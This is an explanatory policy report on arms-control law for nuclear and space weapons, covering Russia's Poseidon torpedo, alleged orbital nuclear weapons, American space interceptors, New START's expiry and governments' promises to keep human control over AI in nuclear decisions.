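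Project Excalibur, part of Reagan's missile defence programme, was meant to use a nuclear explosion in space to power X-ray lasers that would destroy Soviet missiles. Because Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty ruled out keeping such devices in orbit, supporters suggested launching them from submarines once an attack had begun.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear test explosions in space, in the atmosphere and under water. It applies to Russia and the United States, but China and North Korea never joined. The American government has long held that the treaty does not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war.

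### Russia's veto in April 2024

On 24 April 2024 the UN Security Council voted on a draft resolution from the United States and Japan. The draft affirmed Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty and went further than the treaty by calling on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. Thirteen of the 15 members voted for it, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it.

Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, argued that the treaty already banned such weapons, that the United States had political motives, and that the draft ignored every other kind of weapon. Russia and China had proposed an amendment calling for a ban on all weapons in space. It needed nine votes to pass but got seven, with seven members opposed. A separate Russian resolution failed by the same margin in May.

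The complaint that the draft was too narrow is a weak reason for a veto, because a narrow ban would not have prevented a wider one later. Only the call to stop development would have affected a satellite still on the ground, so the veto is what one would expect if Russia were building one. But Russia also had reason to reject an American text plainly aimed at it.

In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 167 to 4, with 6 abstentions, for a non-binding resolution affirming the ban, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. Russia voted against the resolution and China abstained.

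### Rival plans for other weapons in space

Russia and China have proposed a wider ban since 2008. Their draft treaty would forbid states to place any weapon in space, or to use or threaten force against objects there. It would outlaw Golden Dome's space-based interceptors. The United States objects that the draft includes no means of verification and would let states keep building missiles that attack satellites from the ground. China destroyed a satellite with such a missile in 2007, and Russia did so in 2021. If the reports about Shiyan-33 are right, China has also put a weapon in orbit, which the draft would forbid.

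Russia also promotes a promise not to be the first to place weapons in space, and submitted another resolution on it in October 2025, according to a United Nations transcript. Now that the United States has announced that it has weapons in orbit, the promise restrains Russia less, because Russia can deploy its own and say that it was not first.

The General Assembly is divided over these ideas. In 2024 it passed, by 128 votes to 50, a resolution on further measures against an arms race in space, according to Reaching Critical Will, a project that monitors UN disarmament talks. Western states prefer rules on behaviour, such as limits on dangerous tests. One resolution of this kind won 166 votes in committee, with 8 against, according to the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*. The United States promised in 2022 not to conduct destructive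 tests of missiles fired from Earth at satellites. That promise does not cover weapons already in orbit, so it would not restrict tests of the interceptors.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from developing, testing or deploying space-based missile defences. The United States withdrew in 2002, and no other treaty has restored the ban.

### What New START limited

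New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. It counted only intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and bombers, so it did not count Poseidon or the Burevestnik. Either side could ask to discuss a "new kind" of strategic weapon, and American officials argued that Poseidon and the Burevestnik qualified. Russia replied that the treaty did not cover them. The treaty required the two sides to discuss new weapons but not to agree on limits. The twelve Poseidon torpedoes that the Belgorod and the Khabarovsk could carry would have made up less than 1 per cent of Russia's permitted warheads.

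The treaty's expiry on 5 February 2026 therefore changed little for Poseidon. It ended the limits on most of the two countries' other long-range nuclear weapons, along with regular data exchanges and the right to 18 inspections a year. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year, but the two governments had not agreed on this when the treaty expired.

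The expiry also ended each side's promise not to interfere with the other's "national technical means" of verification, chiefly reconnaissance satellites. This matters for weapons in orbit because Russian satellites have been following American reconnaissance satellites.

Another, older gap concerns orbital bombardment. The 1991 START I treaty banned systems that would send nuclear weapons into orbit or partway around the Earth. It expired in 2009, and New START did not renew the ban. The United States never treated partial orbits as a breach of the Outer Space Treaty, so no treaty now clearly forbids the orbital bombardment missiles that American intelligence expects Russia and China to build.

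The Seabed Treaty of 1971 comes closer to covering Poseidon. It forbids states to place nuclear weapons or their launchers on the seabed more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. A fixed launcher for Skif, the rumoured seabed version of Poseidon, would be illegal beyond that limit. But the treaty's negotiators treated a submarine resting on the seabed like any other ship, and Russia could argue that a torpedo waiting there is also a vehicle and therefore exempt.

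### Promises of human control

Most promises about AI and nuclear weapons concern who decides to use the weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government said it would keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the looser US standard for conventional weapons, which requires appropriate human judgment.

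In a July 2022 paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France made a similar joint promise of "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI.

According to *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), the United States put this wording into a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023 but removed it by November, after allies said the subject needed more discussion. Some officials from non-nuclear states feared that a promise of human control would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. The wording returned in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, a document from an international summit on military AI. More than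 60 countries endorsed the document, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan, but China did not.

Two months later, Biden and Xi agreed on the need to keep human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their wording is narrower because it leaves out the actions that inform the decision or carry it out. Neither the understanding nor the earlier promises are legally binding.

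### American law and a bill that failed

The defence act that Congress passed in December 2024 makes it American policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision sets no penalty and does not ban any particular system.

Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu had already proposed a stricter bill in 2023, which would have forbidden the use of federal money "to launch a nuclear weapon using an autonomous weapons system". The ban would have applied to systems without meaningful human control, and would also have covered using them to select targets for a nuclear launch. The bill had not passed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

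In *Modernizing Arms Control*, Guerra (2024) argues that such a law could reassure China without the American concession on Taiwan that Beijing had demanded before further nuclear talks. The reassurance would be limited, because Chinese officials could read the law but could not inspect the classified software. Guerra calls the law essential but insufficient. Its main advantage over a posture review is that a new president could not repeal it without Congress.

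### United Nations votes and Russia's position

The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It urges nuclear states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It does not mention delivery vehicles.

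The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 in December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The opponents included Russia, Israel, North Korea, the United States, Britain and France, although the last three had made a very similar promise three years earlier. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's objection that a broader resolution on military AI could lead to a "global governance regime" for a critical technology. If the United States opposed resolution 80/23 for the same reason, it was objecting more to UN involvement than to human control.

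Russia has not made an equivalent promise. In December 2024 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of its missile forces, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", according to Su and colleagues. His wording leaves room for Russia to change its policy once the technology improves, and he does not command the navy, which will operate Poseidon. In talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has called it inappropriate to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement". Russia, Belarus and North Korea were the only countries to vote against a General Assembly resolution on such weapons in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch (2024).

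Russia's position did not visibly change in 2026. In November a UN committee passed a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, but the text expressly excludes military uses, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

On 19 October, India's delegate told the UN that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). A year earlier, Su and colleagues had listed India among the states without a clear official position. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states have now endorsed some version of this principle. The exceptions are Russia, Israel and North Korea.

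Most of the other pressure in 2026 came from states without nuclear weapons. The Stop Killer Robots campaign reported that 163 states supported a new UN resolution on autonomous weapons. On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear states to ensure human control, but all nine boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). The much larger Non-Proliferation Treaty includes five of the nine, but its review conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

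### After the order to launch

If Russia accepted the wording that Biden and Xi agreed on, Putin could order a Poseidon launch, change his mind two days later, and be unable to contact the torpedo. Russia would still have kept the promise, because a human made the decision to use the weapon.

The American, British and French wording may also cover the weapon's journey, since that could be part of "executing" a decision. But nobody steers a ballistic missile after launch, and these three governments clearly do not think their own missiles break the promise. They may mean that execution ends at launch, or that a person has enough control if the weapon goes to a target that a person chose. Under the second reading, a nuclear torpedo that picked which ships to attack would break the promise, but one sent to a port that a person chose would not. The governments have not publicly settled the question.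 The American policy also covers decisions to "terminate" nuclear use, but it promises only that a human will take part in them, not that a weapon already on its way will receive the order.

A leader could also make the decision long in advance. Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for an American dead hand, the president would choose responses soon after taking office, and software might order one of them years later. Supporters could claim that a human had made the decision, although the president would have known nothing about the actual attack when making it.

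The promises do not cover interceptors in orbit, which are not nuclear weapons. The same infrared data might both trigger an interceptor and warn the president of an attack, but the American promise requires a human role only in the warning, because it informs a nuclear decision.

Directive 3000.09 would apply to the shot. It requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some supervised systems that defend a base or a ship, but this exemption does not seem to cover a constellation that defends a whole country. The review would not guarantee that a person approved each shot. The Pentagon is also rewriting the directive.

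Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons. They believe none is in operation yet, so states would not have to give up anything they already rely on. The ban might have to include aircraft and other vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise evade the ban by calling a vehicle conventional.

A ban on AI-enabled nuclear weapons would be hard to define. If it covered only weapons that select their own targets, it would miss a Poseidon torpedo aimed at a port, but extending it to all uncrewed nuclear weapons would include every nuclear-armed ballistic missile.

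A rule based on travel time might work better. Ballistic missiles and most cruise missiles arrive within a few hours, while the Burevestnik and Poseidon could travel for much longer. States could agree, for example, that any nuclear weapon travelling for more than six hours must be able to receive a recall order. Russia would probably want something in return, such as limits on American interceptors.

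### How the texts apply

For promises that Russia has not made, the table shows what they would require if it did.

| Text | Status | Poseidon | Alleged nuclear-armed satellite | American interceptors in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, Article IV | In force | Not covered | Banned once in orbit | Allowed |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | In force | No nuclear test explosion under water | No nuclear test explosion in space | Not covered |
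| Seabed Treaty | In force | Bans a fixed launcher on the seabed beyond 12 nautical miles; a waiting torpedo is disputable | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Ended in 2002 | Not covered | Not covered | Banned |
| New START | Expired in February 2026 | Not counted, though the United States could ask to discuss it | Not counted | Not limited |
| American, British and French promise of 2022 | Not binding; Russia has not joined | Human control of the order; unclear for the journey | Human control of the order to detonate | Not covered, except for data that inform a nuclear decision |
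| American-Chinese understanding of 2024 | Not binding; Russia has not joined | Human decision to launch | Human decision to detonate, possibly made in advance | Not covered |
| UN resolution 80/23 | Not binding; Russia and the United States voted against | Human control of command systems, not of the torpedo | Human control of command systems | Not covered |
| Markey and Lieu's bill | Not passed | Would bind only the United States | Would bind only the United States | Not covered |
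| Russian and Chinese draft treaty | Not adopted | Not covered | Banned once in orbit | Banned |

### Checking what a rival has built

The Outer Space Treaty gives nobody the right to inspect a satellite before launch or in orbit. In 1988 the Soviet Union proposed an international inspectorate that would examine payloads at launch sites, but states never created one. Such inspections would have been the best chance to find a warhead, because inspectors could have put a radiation detector next to the spacecraft.

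An experiment in 1989 showed that radiation detectors can find a nuclear warhead on a ship. American and Soviet scientists boarded the Soviet cruiser Slava in the Black Sea and detected radiation from a warhead inside a missile launcher. A Soviet helicopter with a different detector also detected it from a few tens of metres away. Thick shielding could hide some of the radiation, but it would add weight and arouse suspicion.

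Inspection in orbit is much harder. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so a signal detectable at 50 metres is 10,000 times weaker at 5 km. Natural radiation in space would also interfere with the measurement. An inspecting satellite would probably have to come close and stay there, which the other satellite's owner could mistake for preparation for an attack.

Counting submarines and satellites is easier than checking the software in weapons. Satellite photographs can show how many submarines Russia has built for Poseidon, and tracking can show how many satellites are in an American constellation. Neither can show whether a torpedo has a recall receiver or whether an interceptor needs a person's approval to fire. Even if Russia let American inspectors examine Poseidon's software, it could install another version after they left.

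States may therefore find it easier to agree on rules for behaviour that others can see. Su and colleagues suggest building on Cold War agreements, such as the 1972 agreement that set rules for American and Soviet ships and aircraft meeting at sea. A similar agreement for space could set a minimum distance between satellites. Satellite trackers could check compliance without knowing whether people or software controlled the approach, but the agreement would not cover a torpedo that cannot be recalled.

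### Searching for ways to fail

A country can also look for dangerous faults in its own nuclear systems without a treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for regular, independent reviews of everything that could lead to accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. It argues that a human in the loop is not enough protection if that person depends on AI assessments or has too little time to question them.

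The United States held such a review in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN. It led the navy to add locks to its submarine-launched missiles, which crews could previously fire without a code from outside. The government commissioned another review in 2022.

AI makes weapons harder to review. Earlier reviewers could assume that a system would behave largely as its designers intended and that engineers could test it adequately. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that these assumptions may not hold for AI. Software also changes often, so a review may be out of date after the next update.

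Reviewers would need to examine what happens if the Poseidon torpedo misses a recall order, receives a forged one or has a clock fault. They would also need to check who has the authority to switch on automatic firing for the interceptors.

It is in Russia's interest to do this, because a torpedo that destroyed a city after a ceasefire could bring nuclear retaliation. Russia could correct any faults while keeping the results secret, but a secret review would not reassure the United States. A government that has spent years promoting a weapon also may not welcome a finding that it is unsafe. Resolution 80/23 asks nuclear states to report voluntarily on their safeguards. A report could state how often recall tests succeeded without revealing the codes or radio frequencies, though other states would have to trust the figures.
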